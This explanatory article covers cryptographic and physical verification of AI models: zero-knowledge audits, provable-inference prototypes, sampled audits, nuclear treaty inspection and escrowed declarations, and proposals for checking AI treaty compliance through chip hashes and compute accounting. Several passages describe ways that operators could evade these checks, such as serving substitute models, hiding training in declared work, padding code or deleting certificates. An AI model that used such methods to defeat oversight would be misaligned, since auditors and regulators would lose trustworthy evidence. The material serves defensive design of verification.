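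Researchers proposed auditing with zero-knowledge proofs as early as 2015, but their methods didn't extend to modern neural networks. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZKAudit, a protocol that extends such audits to modern neural networks and also covers the training data.

The developer first publishes a commitment to every training example. A public source of random numbers then sets the order of the examples in training, so the developer can't pick a convenient one. The developer proves the weight update for each batch and publishes a commitment to the final weights. A user can then propose any function of the data and the weights, and the developer runs it and proves the result.

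A regulator could ask the insurer how many of its training records include the customer's nationality. If the answer is zero, the insurer could prove it without revealing any records. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest similar checks for copyrighted works in training data and for social networks that secretly hide certain posts. For small models, ZKAudit serves the same purpose as the trusted build, which links a voting machine's program to its source code.

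In 2024 an audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Each proof took about 10 milliseconds to check but much longer to produce. Proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds at the lowest precision compared, and each additional bit nearly doubled the time, up to 328 seconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also considered a method in which several parties compute jointly on data that stays hidden. They estimated that training an eight-layer network that way, with protection against cheating, could cost $450,000 in network fees alone.

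ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and can't detect false records in the training data. It also can't yet handle large models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, still lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

### Anthropic's prototype and the cost of a proof

Proving that one answer came from a particular model takes far less work than proving a training run. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic publicly committed to developing a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to specific weights.

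Anthropic released the FlashProve prototype in early November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) names collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the code repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact and that Anthropic has announced no integration into its commercial Claude services. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* adds that developers would have to publish a cryptographic fingerprint, in effect a commitment, for every model they release.

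Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One Nvidia H100 chip proves about 110 tokens per second, or an average of one 1,024-token request every nine seconds. FlashProve reaches this speed with batches of 24 requests, according to Solberg (2026) in *Sable*, so a whole batch takes nearly four minutes.

The provider also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights. The commitment lasts for about 16 million requests, or 16 years of quotes for an insurer that issues a million a year. A chatbot provider that proved a billion answers a day would use it up in 23 minutes.

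Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a complete reply from a model with 32 billion weights. At public prices for computing, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so a million such proofs cost $64,000. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than the older system behind the 803-second figure quoted earlier. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. It therefore suits auditors of models whose weights are already public, and the insurer couldn't use it.

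A third system tries to prove the calculation that a provider's chips actually perform, including rounding. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, describes a method that checks random parts of this calculation. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
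| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights |
| Hardware | One Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | One Nvidia RTX 6000D |
| Proving time | 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 570 seconds for one reply |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB | 8 MB |
| Checking time | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core | 11 seconds on a processor |
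| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but the security proof is incomplete |

FlashProve and Sable avoid the rounding problem by proving an integer version of the model, in which every calculation has one exact result. The integer version doesn't always give the same answers as the original. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the integer model's top choices at every token.

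A provider therefore has to serve the integer version, because it can't use that version to prove replies from the ordinary one. The auditor has to test the integer version too, or the certificate will be about a different model from the one customers use. Using integers lowers quality somewhat. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. The insurer's model only has to produce a price, so it would be easier to build in integers from the start.

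FlashProve has a looser check that accepts some tokens other than the top choice, but a substitute model could also pass it more easily. The main benchmark checked only one token per request, though checking every token made no measurable difference to speed. The team proved the protocol's security with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but according to Help Net Security, they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

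Enter.co's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could demand proof that a company serves only approved models. To rule out other models, the regulator would have to require a proof with every answer, and customers' software would have to enforce this, as with signed answers from enclaves. A FlashProve proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary system takes to process the prompt, so even proving one answer in a hundred would take nearly as much GPU time as processing all the prompts.

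### A registrar who fixes the identifier

In the insurer's case, the company computes its own commitment and nobody else sees the weights. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) have a trusted registrar compute the commitment instead. The publisher submits the architecture and weights before anyone uses the model. The registrar checks that the submission has the declared structure and that its numbers are within the permitted range, commits to each table of weights, and publishes an identifier for the model.

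The range check matters because these proofs use arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. If numbers can grow large enough to wrap around, a provider can change a calculation and still satisfy the equations.

Each proof refers to the registrar's identifier, the customer's input and a fresh number that prevents the provider from reusing an old proof. The customer's software can then check the proof without storing the weights. The software sends some of the public arithmetic to an outside worker, so the design fails if the worker and the provider collude.

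The proof covers the additions and multiplications that make up most of the model's computation. It assumes the results of some other steps, such as dividing by a square root, are correct. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't yet verify a language model's answer from beginning to end.

An insurance regulator could act as registrar and issue an identifier such as "Motor 2026-4". It would know that the commitment matched the files it had received, and it could tell customers when a newer model had replaced them. But the registrar would have to see the insurer's secret weights, and thieves might target it. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem because their registered models are public. Their protocol doesn't guarantee that a model was registered correctly, so any mistake the registrar makes carries over into every later proof.

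### Proving a sample of the answers

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE for providers that lack the resources to prove everything. The provider first commits to a reference model, which is the full-precision version of its model. It serves customers with its usual faster version, and whenever that version chooses a token, the provider logs the scores of all candidate tokens and commits to the log.

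The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proof only after the answers arrive. The provider then has to compute the scores the reference model would have given and prove how far the logged scores are from them. The reference model has to follow the tokens in the log, because one different token early on could change the rest of the answer.

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 62%, 30% and 8% in the log, and of 61%, 31% and 8% in the reference model. An auditor can measure the distance between them by adding up the absolute differences and halving the total, which gives 1 percentage point. Rounding could explain a gap that small. If a cheaper model had produced probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, the distance would be 21 points. One large distance might be a fluke, so the auditor looks at the distribution of distances over many tokens. A different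 model makes the distances larger overall, while lower precision spreads them out.

The method can also catch overbilling. Some providers charge for reasoning tokens that customers never see, and a provider that bills for extra ones has to log steps that the reference model wouldn't have taken.

Guo and colleagues report that IMMACULATE reduced throughput by less than 1% and reliably distinguished honest from dishonest service in their experiments. Proving the 3,000 audited requests in their example would take one H100 about eight hours at FlashProve's speed, if each request had 1,024 tokens. This estimate is rough because IMMACULATE proves a different calculation from the one FlashProve proves.

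Sampling doesn't suit the insurer well, because IMMACULATE assumes cheating on at least 10% of requests and an insurer might overcharge only one customer in a thousand. But that customer may well suspect something herself, so the insurer could sign every quote together with c, keep the details, and produce a proof only when a customer challenges the price. If one customer in a thousand did so, a million quotes would require 1,000 proofs.

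*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares full zero-knowledge proofs with sampling and enclaves, and finds the proofs most suitable for audits on demand.

### Fix the model before disclosing the audit data

Luck and colleagues found in July 2026 that certificates of this kind can fail when their assumptions don't hold in practice. Regulators should require a company to commit to its model before the auditor discloses the test data. A dated public log makes this easy to check. If the insurer's commitment appears on Monday and the auditor sends the test data on Tuesday, the insurer can't have adapted the committed model to that data.

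The file also has to be new. The insurer could have seen a public benchmark long before it committed. It has also seen any file from an earlier audit, because it needs the file to run the model and produce the proof. If the model fails and the insurer revises it, the insurer needs a new commitment and the auditor needs a new file. Inventing another 5,000 customers takes little effort, but to test the model on real accident records, the auditor needs a supply of records that the insurer has never seen.

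Even with new files, a bad model can pass by luck if the insurer tries often enough, as with the retrained versions of a medical device. But each attempt needs its own commitment, so the regulator can count the attempts in the log and ask about the failures.

The auditor should also commit to the test file before the insurer publishes c, so that the insurer can't later claim that the auditor picked the customers to make it fail.

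### Whether it was the right property

Scaramuzza and colleagues treat a proof as evidence that auditors still have to assess against the legal requirements. A model can pass the insurer's test and still charge women more on average. The test lists each invented customer once as a man and once as a woman, with all other details identical. Suppose the model charges part-time workers 20% more, and that 40% of the women and 10% of the men it insures work part time. The model passes because each invented customer has the same job in both listings. But if nothing else differs between the insured men and women, women pay on average 8% more than the full-time price and men pay 2% more, so women pay about 6% more than men.

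Every proof in this case is valid, and every customer can confirm that her price came from the certified model. If the auditor had used the same cryptography to test average premiums instead, the model would have failed a 2% limit. But the regulator might want to allow the surcharge if part-time workers have more accidents. Somebody has to settle the accident figures and what the law counts as discrimination before the auditor writes the test.

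## Nuclear arms control: declared inventories and committed declarations

A state that joins an arms control treaty has to account for everything the treaty limits, whereas an insurer that wants a certificate commits to one model. The state also has to convince a rival that expects it to cheat. The United States and Russia did this for their long-range nuclear weapons under New START, which was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. Its inspectors checked individual missiles and bombers against a declared list. Researchers have since proposed a way for a state to commit to such a list before revealing what is on it.

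### Missiles with serial numbers

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not (TASS, *FACTBOX*, 2026). To show that they were within these limits, the two countries kept an extensive database of the weapons' locations, numbers and technical characteristics (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2018). They exchanged updated data twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. By February 2023 they had sent 25,449 notifications, or about six a day.

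Every missile and bomber in the database had a unique identifier. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the owner applied the identifier with its own technology, chose its size, and could never change it. If a missile came in a launch canister, the owner put the identifier on both the missile's first stage and the canister. Once the missile was deployed, the identifier also had to appear on or near the launcher. Inspectors could read it from a spot their escort chose.

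Suppose the database lists missile 0417 in storage at base A. If an inspector reads 0417 at base B, either a notification is missing or a second missile has the same number. If an inspector reads a number that isn't in the database, the missile is undeclared. A single missile that didn't match the database was therefore enough to show a violation. Without identifiers, inspectors would have had to count every missile in the country at about the same time to prove that there were too many.

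The owner assigns the identifier, as with the software number on a car. Russia could have painted the same identifier, 0417, on two missiles, but to avoid detection it would have had to keep the second one away from every base American inspectors might visit.

New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One", at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could also count the warheads on a missile they had picked. Eight were "Type Two", at places with only non-deployed weapons. The earlier START I treaty had allowed 28 a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that one Type One inspection covered what had taken two inspections under START I.

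Inspectors named the site only after landing at an agreed point of entry, because a host that knew the destination in advance could have moved things. They had up to four hours after landing to name it, and the host then had to restrict movements there until they arrived. A scale diagram of each site showed its boundaries and the buildings meant for missiles, so both sides knew where inspectors could look. Roads between separate parts of a base weren't part of the site, and a missile on one of them was exempt from inspection until it arrived.

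To look for undeclared weapons outside the declared sites, the two countries relied on satellites, which the treaty forbade them to obstruct. This was reasonable for silos and submarines, which are large and take a long time to build. It would not have worked for warheads in storage, which the treaty didn't limit. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads in each country, fewer than half deployed.

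### How the inspections ended

The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them before the treaty ended almost six years later. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspectors, complaining that sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States. That September it declared 1,549 warheads, one fewer than the limit. The Arms Control Association reports that the US government thought Russia was probably within the limit at the end of 2022, but without inspections the government couldn't determine that Russia had been within it all year.

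Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, this ended the data exchanges and notifications about the location and status of weapons, though Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits and to keep announcing missile launches. The United States halted Russian inspections in June, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. By January 2025, the US State Department (2025) could no longer give Congress totals for Russia's forces, and it said that without the notifications it had lost a principal source of information about weapons Russia had eliminated or converted.

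New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had not taken up Moscow's offer to keep the main limits and that the two sides were not talking. In November, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which falls well short of a new treaty. The missiles presumably still carry their identifiers, but American inspectors cannot read them.

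### Committing to a list of targets

A treaty that covered every warhead would need far more revealing declarations than New START did. In 1997 the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that such declarations could include the location, type and status of every nuclear explosive device, and the history of every one ever made. The declared locations would give the other side a list of targets if relations broke down.

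This is an even bigger problem for a country with a small arsenal. The United States has asked North Korea for a full declaration of its nuclear sites, and North Korea has good reason to fear what the United States might do with one. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) is about how to encourage reluctant states to declare their warheads early. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a scheme in which North Korea would write a complete declaration at the start, publish only a commitment to it, and reveal the declaration site by site as the talks progressed. The paper calls this an escrow, although no third party has to hold anything.

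Philippe and colleagues use a hash tree so that North Korea could prove what it had written about one site without showing the entire declaration, as it would have to if it hashed the declaration as a single file. The same structure lets outsiders check that the operator of a public signature log has not tampered with it.

### A tree with four sites

Suppose a state has four sites. It draws a long random number for each site, r₁ to r₄, and hashes each site's entry together with its number. It then hashes the results in pairs, and hashes the two pair values together. The hashes here are again invented and shortened.

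| Site | Entry | Hash of the entry and its random number | Hash over the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 missiles | 2b9e | a5c1 |
| 2 | 12 warheads | c47d | a5c1 |
| 3 | Uranium plant | 61fa | 37d8 |
| 4 | 6 warheads | 8e03 | 37d8 |

The top hash, computed from a5c1 and 37d8, is f290. The state publishes this value and nothing else.

A year later it agrees to open site 3. It gives the inspectors the entry, the random number r₃ and two hashes from the tree, 8e03 and a5c1. They compute

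Hash(uranium plant‖r₃) = 61fa

Hash(61fa‖8e03) = 37d8

Hash(a5c1‖37d8) = f290.

The last value matches the published one, so the entry was in the original declaration. The inspectors can now travel to site 3 and see whether there is a uranium plant.

They have learned almost nothing about the other sites. They have 8e03, which comes from site 4, and could easily guess "6 warheads", but they can't test the guess without r₄. For sites 1 and 2 together, they have only a single value, a5c1.

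The state can't rewrite the unopened entries either. Suppose it now wants to claim that site 4 had only 2 warheads. The new entry has a different hash, say 19b7, which changes the hash over the pair to 5c60 and the top hash to d31e. The inspectors already have f290. The state may pick any random number it likes for the new entry, but nobody knows how to find one that brings the hash back to 8e03. (With four-character hashes it would take about 65,000 attempts, which is why real ones are longer.)

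A tree with four entries would reveal that the state has at most four sites. Philippe and colleagues avoid this by covering the map of North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, and giving each point its own entry in the tree. They expect only 100 to 200 of these points to contain a site. The rest hold a commitment to "nothing here", which can't be distinguished from a commitment to a site until it is opened. To open one point, North Korea would supply 18 other hashes from the tree, or 576 bytes.

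North Korea could also reveal the information about each site in two stages. The first stage would give the type of facility, its status and a hash of the second stage. The second would give the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium, and North Korea could withhold it until just before an inspection. Each entry would also include a random number from the inspectors, so that they would know the commitment was made after they supplied the number.

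Two rivals may not trust the same hash function, since each might suspect the other of knowing a flaw in it. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side propose one, and that the two sides combine them so that cheating would require breaking both.

### An unaltered declaration can still be false

When an opened entry matches f290, the inspectors know that the state wrote it before publishing f290 and hasn't changed it since. The entry may still have been false when the state wrote it, and the declaration may leave things out. A state with a secret fifth site can enter "nothing here" at that point on the map, and its commitment will be as valid as an honest one.

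Visits can catch false entries. Suppose a state declares 150 sites and gives false inventories for 10 of them. If inspectors choose 18 sites at random, the yearly limit under New START, they have about a 73% chance of visiting at least one of the 10. If the state chooses the order, it can leave those 10 until last. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. The state also has to agree not to move weapons between sites, and satellites have to monitor for movements. Otherwise, the state could move weapons the week before a visit to make a false entry true.

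A state can choose sites at random even without a treaty partner. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes how a country could limit its missiles voluntarily and periodically show that some of its silos are empty. A public source of random numbers would select the silos, and anyone with satellite images could check them.

Random visits are very unlikely to find a site that the state left out. If 18 inspectors each went to a random point on the North Korean grid, the chance that one of them would land on a single hidden site is about 0.01%. Inspectors need a lead, such as a satellite image or a defector's report. Under the scheme, the United States would give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would open that point in the tree. If it had declared a site there, both sides would wait for the planned inspection. If it had declared nothing, it would have to allow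 a special inspection. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start.

This works only if the United States has good intelligence and North Korea lets the inspectors in. Challenges would also have to be limited, because each answer reveals whether North Korea has declared a site at that point. A country that could ask about all 151,200 points would get the list of targets that the scheme was meant to withhold.

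North Korea's first nuclear declaration shows how inspectors find omissions. In 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. The agency's chemical analysis pointed to several operations over several years, and satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. When the agency demanded a special inspection in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If North Korea had published a hash of its declaration in 1992, the hash would still have matched the declaration and wouldn't have revealed the omissions. Inspectors found the discrepancy because making plutonium leaves waste, and the waste didn't fit what North Korea had declared.

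*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) translates treaty rules into a cryptographic system in which each side can challenge the other's past commitments and check selected parts of its inventory. As in earlier work, these rules would not flag a warhead that was never entered in the inventory.

Repeated commitments make a lie harder to maintain. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state could sign a new commitment every period and include a hash of the previous one, so that it couldn't later deny any of them. A state that hid a warhead would have to leave it out of every new declaration, and if inspectors found the warhead, they would have a dated series of false statements.

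### Where weights differ from missiles

A missile's identifier belongs to one object, so if missile 0417 is at base A, it can't also be at base B. But every identical copy of a file has the same hash. If inspectors find the registered weights at data centre A, copies may also be in use at B, C and D, because copying the weights removes nothing from A. A 2-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive, which could be carried out without being detected by satellite.

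The same problem arises when a treaty requires a state to destroy something. New START inspectors could read the identifier on an eliminated solid-fuel missile and cross it off the list. But an inspector who watches an operator delete a set of weights learns only that one copy is gone. Limiting the number of copies therefore depends on physical custody of the weights, and proposals for AI treaties focus on inspecting data centres, which are much harder to hide than copies of weights.

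A developer can make a new checkpoint in hours by compressing a model or training it a little further, far less time than a state needs to build a missile. A list exchanged twice a year would therefore be out of date almost immediately. Notifications could handle the volume. The provider in the earlier example had 17 releases a year, each in several forms, which came to 204 hashes. Ten such providers would send about 2,000 notifications a year, close to the 2,100 or so a year that the United States and Russia sent together.

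Challenges are harder to adapt to models. The North Korean scheme relies on a map, because a suspicious site has coordinates whether or not the state has declared it, and there is no equivalent map for models. Inspectors who obtained a copy of a suspicious model could ask whether its hash was in the declaration, but a state could declare the model, change one bit in the copy it used secretly, and truthfully answer no. The inspectors would have proof of an undeclared file, but they would need to compare the two sets of weights to learn that it was practically the same as a declared one.

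Weights are easier to check than missiles in one respect. The inspector computes the hash from the files, so nobody can pass off different weights under a registered hash. The rule about unlisted missiles also works for weights, since a single unlisted hash on a declared server is enough to reveal an undeclared checkpoint. But the inspector has to reach the server before somebody deletes the file, and four hours' notice would be plenty of time to delete it.

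## Declared models in proposals for AI treaty verification

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips periodically hash the weights in their memory and store the hashes where their owners can't alter them, as part of a treaty on the training of very large models. Inspectors could later read a hash and ask which declared model it came from. An operator would gain little by deleting a file of weights before an inspection, because the chips that used it would still hold a record.

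Shavit and the researchers who followed him concentrate on how a state could check a rival's declarations about its models without learning secret details of the models. They mostly leave governments to decide what a treaty should forbid.

### Hashes recorded during training

A large model doesn't fit into the memory of one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments, on average once every ten days in his example. It copies the chip's weights to the owner's storage, hashes them, and either keeps the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing is random so that the owner doesn't know when to swap in harmless weights.

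Unlike in a registry, the developer here doesn't choose which checkpoint to hash. The hash will usually come from the middle of a training run, so it won't be in any list of released models. The owner has to explain it with a training transcript, which consists of the training data in order, the settings of the training program and the checkpoints saved along the way. An owner who can't explain a hash is in much the same position as a state with a missile that isn't in the treaty database.

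At first the owner hands over only hashes of its transcripts. It later reveals the transcripts themselves inside a *trusted cluster*, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspectors pick a few stretches between saved checkpoints. They rerun the training from the start of each stretch and check that the result is close to the next checkpoint, since rounding differences make an exact match unlikely.

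A dishonest owner might invent a transcript that ends at the recorded weights. The simplest lie is that no training had yet taken place and the weights were the random numbers from which training starts. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from numbers that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that inspectors can reproduce them. The owner could also be required to commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. But committing in advance doesn't work if the model generates its own training data during the run, as in some reinforcement learning.

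Shavit leaves open the problem of how to check transcripts reliably. Researchers had already defeated the method he builds on, and a state might be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training run. The inspectors' main advantage is that the owner must submit its transcript without knowing all the tests they will use.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have since greatly reduced the overhead of keeping this kind of record, although they designed their system for researchers who want to trust each other's papers. The system computes a small fingerprint of the weights at each training step, adds it to a signed chain of records, and replays a few randomly chosen steps to check them. For a model with 2 billion weights, this slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. The practical version relies on a deliberately obscured program on the trainer's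 own machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge or modify, though an intelligence agency would have good reason to try.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden training run. Suppose a treaty limits training to 1.27 × 10^26 operations, and a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips secretly trains a model with twice that many. Only hashes from the second half of the run are evidence of a violation, because the company could lawfully have stopped before then. If the second half takes a year, it occupies about 4,030 chips, or 4% of the company's total.

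At one hash every ten days, a chip has a 95% chance of recording at least one in a month. A random inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and 60 inspections over the year have a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 90%.

Shavit calculated the inspections per year that would give a 90% chance for limits of different sizes.

| Limit on training operations | Owner of 100,000 chips | Owner of 10 million chips |
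|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

If several companies each contributed some of their chips to a forbidden run, inspectors would have to treat the world's chips as a single stock. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

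The figures depend on every chip keeping the record. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Some owners also use these chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw no simple way for the firmware to distinguish it from AI work. He proposed exempting a share of the chips at first and pressing owners to reduce that share over time.

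Shavit mentions that chips could also record the weights of a deployed model, which would link it to a declared training run. But the scheme covers only specialised chips in data centres. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy it undetected and run it on consumer hardware.

### The same weights in testing and in deployment

If a treaty required states to test their models and share the results, each side would want to know that the other had tested the model it deploys. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest loading the same code and weights into an enclave for both evaluation and deployment. Both states would approve the code, and the verifier would compare the attestations. Schnabl and colleagues later built a small version of this for audits.

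Matching attestations wouldn't rule out other models or copies on other machines, and Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model. They consider it promising to secure the weights so that they can't leave a data centre, and then monitor that data centre closely.

Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of the enclave method to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips would withstand a determined state. Most of the methods in their report would need years of research and development. One of the quicker ones is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They thought engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

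Where the technology isn't ready, the proposals would often rely on physical access. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. With enough access, they could also hash the weights on the servers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as deployable today, but says it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework by Brundage and others for auditing AI, whose top level combines short-notice inspections with hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring. Brundage and his co-authors considered that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". If a treaty had to start next year, inspectors could visit sites and use cameras, but they probably couldn't prove which weights every chip was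 using.

Inspectors may not need to identify models at all if a treaty only limits training. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. Such a group can receive questions and send text, but it can't exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. The operator could still use the chips to serve an undeclared model.

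### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how inspectors might check a state's declarations. This working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on 18 expert interviews. It divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of AI chips, and subdivides each.

| What the verifier has to establish | How a state could cheat |
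|---|---|
| Declared models and answers come from the declared weights, code and data | Declare one model and run another |
| Declared models comply with the rules | Declare a model honestly and hope nobody notices that it lacks a required approval |
| Declared data centres do no other large-scale work | Train a secret model on spare chips |
| There are no other large data centres or collections of chips | Build a hidden data centre |

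A matching hash helps with the first row, and with the second if an evaluator tested those exact weights, but not with the last two. A state will presumably cheat where it is least likely to get caught, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by the row where it is weakest.

"Verifying International Agreements on AI" describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four rows of the table. The three technical layers are security features in the AI chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. With several layers in place, the system could still work if one failed.

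In the first layer, chips would produce *workload certificates*, signed statements that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that an answer came from a particular model and request. Secure boot is supposed to let a chip start only with approved control software, so the operator can't remove the program that writes the certificates. The operator has to declare where in memory it keeps the weights and data, and the software checks the declaration. Otherwise the operator could disguise a forbidden model's weights as an output file.

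An operator could hide a job by deleting its certificate. To make such deletions detectable, a chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has signed. If the count is 4,000 and the operator supplies 3,998, two are missing. Alternatively, chips could slow down unless they regularly delivered their certificates and received a confirmation.

For chips without trustworthy security features, inspectors could re-run randomly chosen parts of the declared work on hardware they have secured. They would repeat short stretches of training, as in Shavit's scheme, or regenerate a sample of a model's answers. Baker and colleagues think the randomness in generating answers can be controlled with little overhead, and the bit-identical results described at the beginning support this view. Repeated training still differs somewhat from the original run, but in the few experiments so far these differences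 were small compared with the signs of cheating.

Successful re-execution shows that the declared code and weights produce the declared results. But the operator also wrote the code, which might send safety-related questions to a second, more cautious model. A re-run would reproduce those cautious answers. The "training" program might also ignore most of its data and copy in finished weights hidden in one of the files.

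Baker and colleagues suggest requiring code to have the recognisable structure of a training program and using an AI model to inspect the code. They would also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on most recently, as is typical of genuinely trained models. They acknowledge that these tests are rules of thumb and that someone may find an attack that passes them all.

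### Three declared models and a remainder

Even if every declaration is true, the chips may also have done undeclared work. Baker and colleagues would look for it through *compute accounting*, which compares a data centre's total computing with the amount needed for the declared work.

Suppose Example Labs has a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. In a 30-day month, the chips can provide 14.4 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The company declares three models.

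| Declared use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Training Heron 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Serving Heron 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Serving Heron 1.2 Lite | 1.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 0.9 |
| **Total declared** | **13.0** |
| **Capacity** | **14.4** |
| **Remainder** | **1.4** |

The remainder is equivalent to about 1,940 chips working all month. If each chip had a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, Shavit's figure for an H100, and reached 40% of that in practice, together they could carry out about 2 × 10^24 operations in the month. Five such months would be enough to train a model with 10^25 operations, the threshold above which EU law presumes systemic risk.

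A company with a secret model would be unlikely to leave the gap in its accounts. If it declared the 1.4 million hours as idle time, power sensors should expose this, because a working chip draws far more power than an idle one. It would do better to exaggerate how much computing its declared models needed.

Suppose Example Labs instead adds the hidden hours to Heron 2.0 and declares 6.3 million chip-hours for 9 billion answers, or 7 chip-hours per 10,000 answers. Inspectors choose 10,000 answers at random and re-run them on the same type of chip, which takes only 5.4 chip-hours.

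Example Labs could reply, perhaps truthfully, that its software was inefficient that month. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the program. Inspectors would need to estimate how fast a well-run service should be and how much power it should use, then question work that took much longer.

A company could declare the same job twice, or submit code padded with unnecessary calculations that it never performed. Inspectors can search for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues consider padded code the hardest of these tricks to counter. They suggest checking whether the declared model performs as well as it should for the amount of computing the company claims to have used on it.

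Researchers are still testing how well electrical measurements can reveal hidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew while it trained models, served them and did other work. Some of the training was hidden inside declared serving. A single chip is an easier case than a data centre, where an operator could spread a secret job over thousands of chips.

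Any measurement also has a margin of error, and the same percentage error matters more in a larger data centre. If inspectors can measure total computing to within 5%, they could miss the equivalent of 1,000 chips running all month at Example Labs, or 10,000 in a data centre with 200,000 chips. An agreement should therefore limit the unexplained chip-hours across all of a state's data centres, as well as the unexplained percentage in each.

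### What happens on a few hundred chips

Baker and colleagues cover only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips for several months. This includes training the most advanced models and serving them to many users. A lower threshold would require more precise measurements and more intrusion into small companies and even personal computers.

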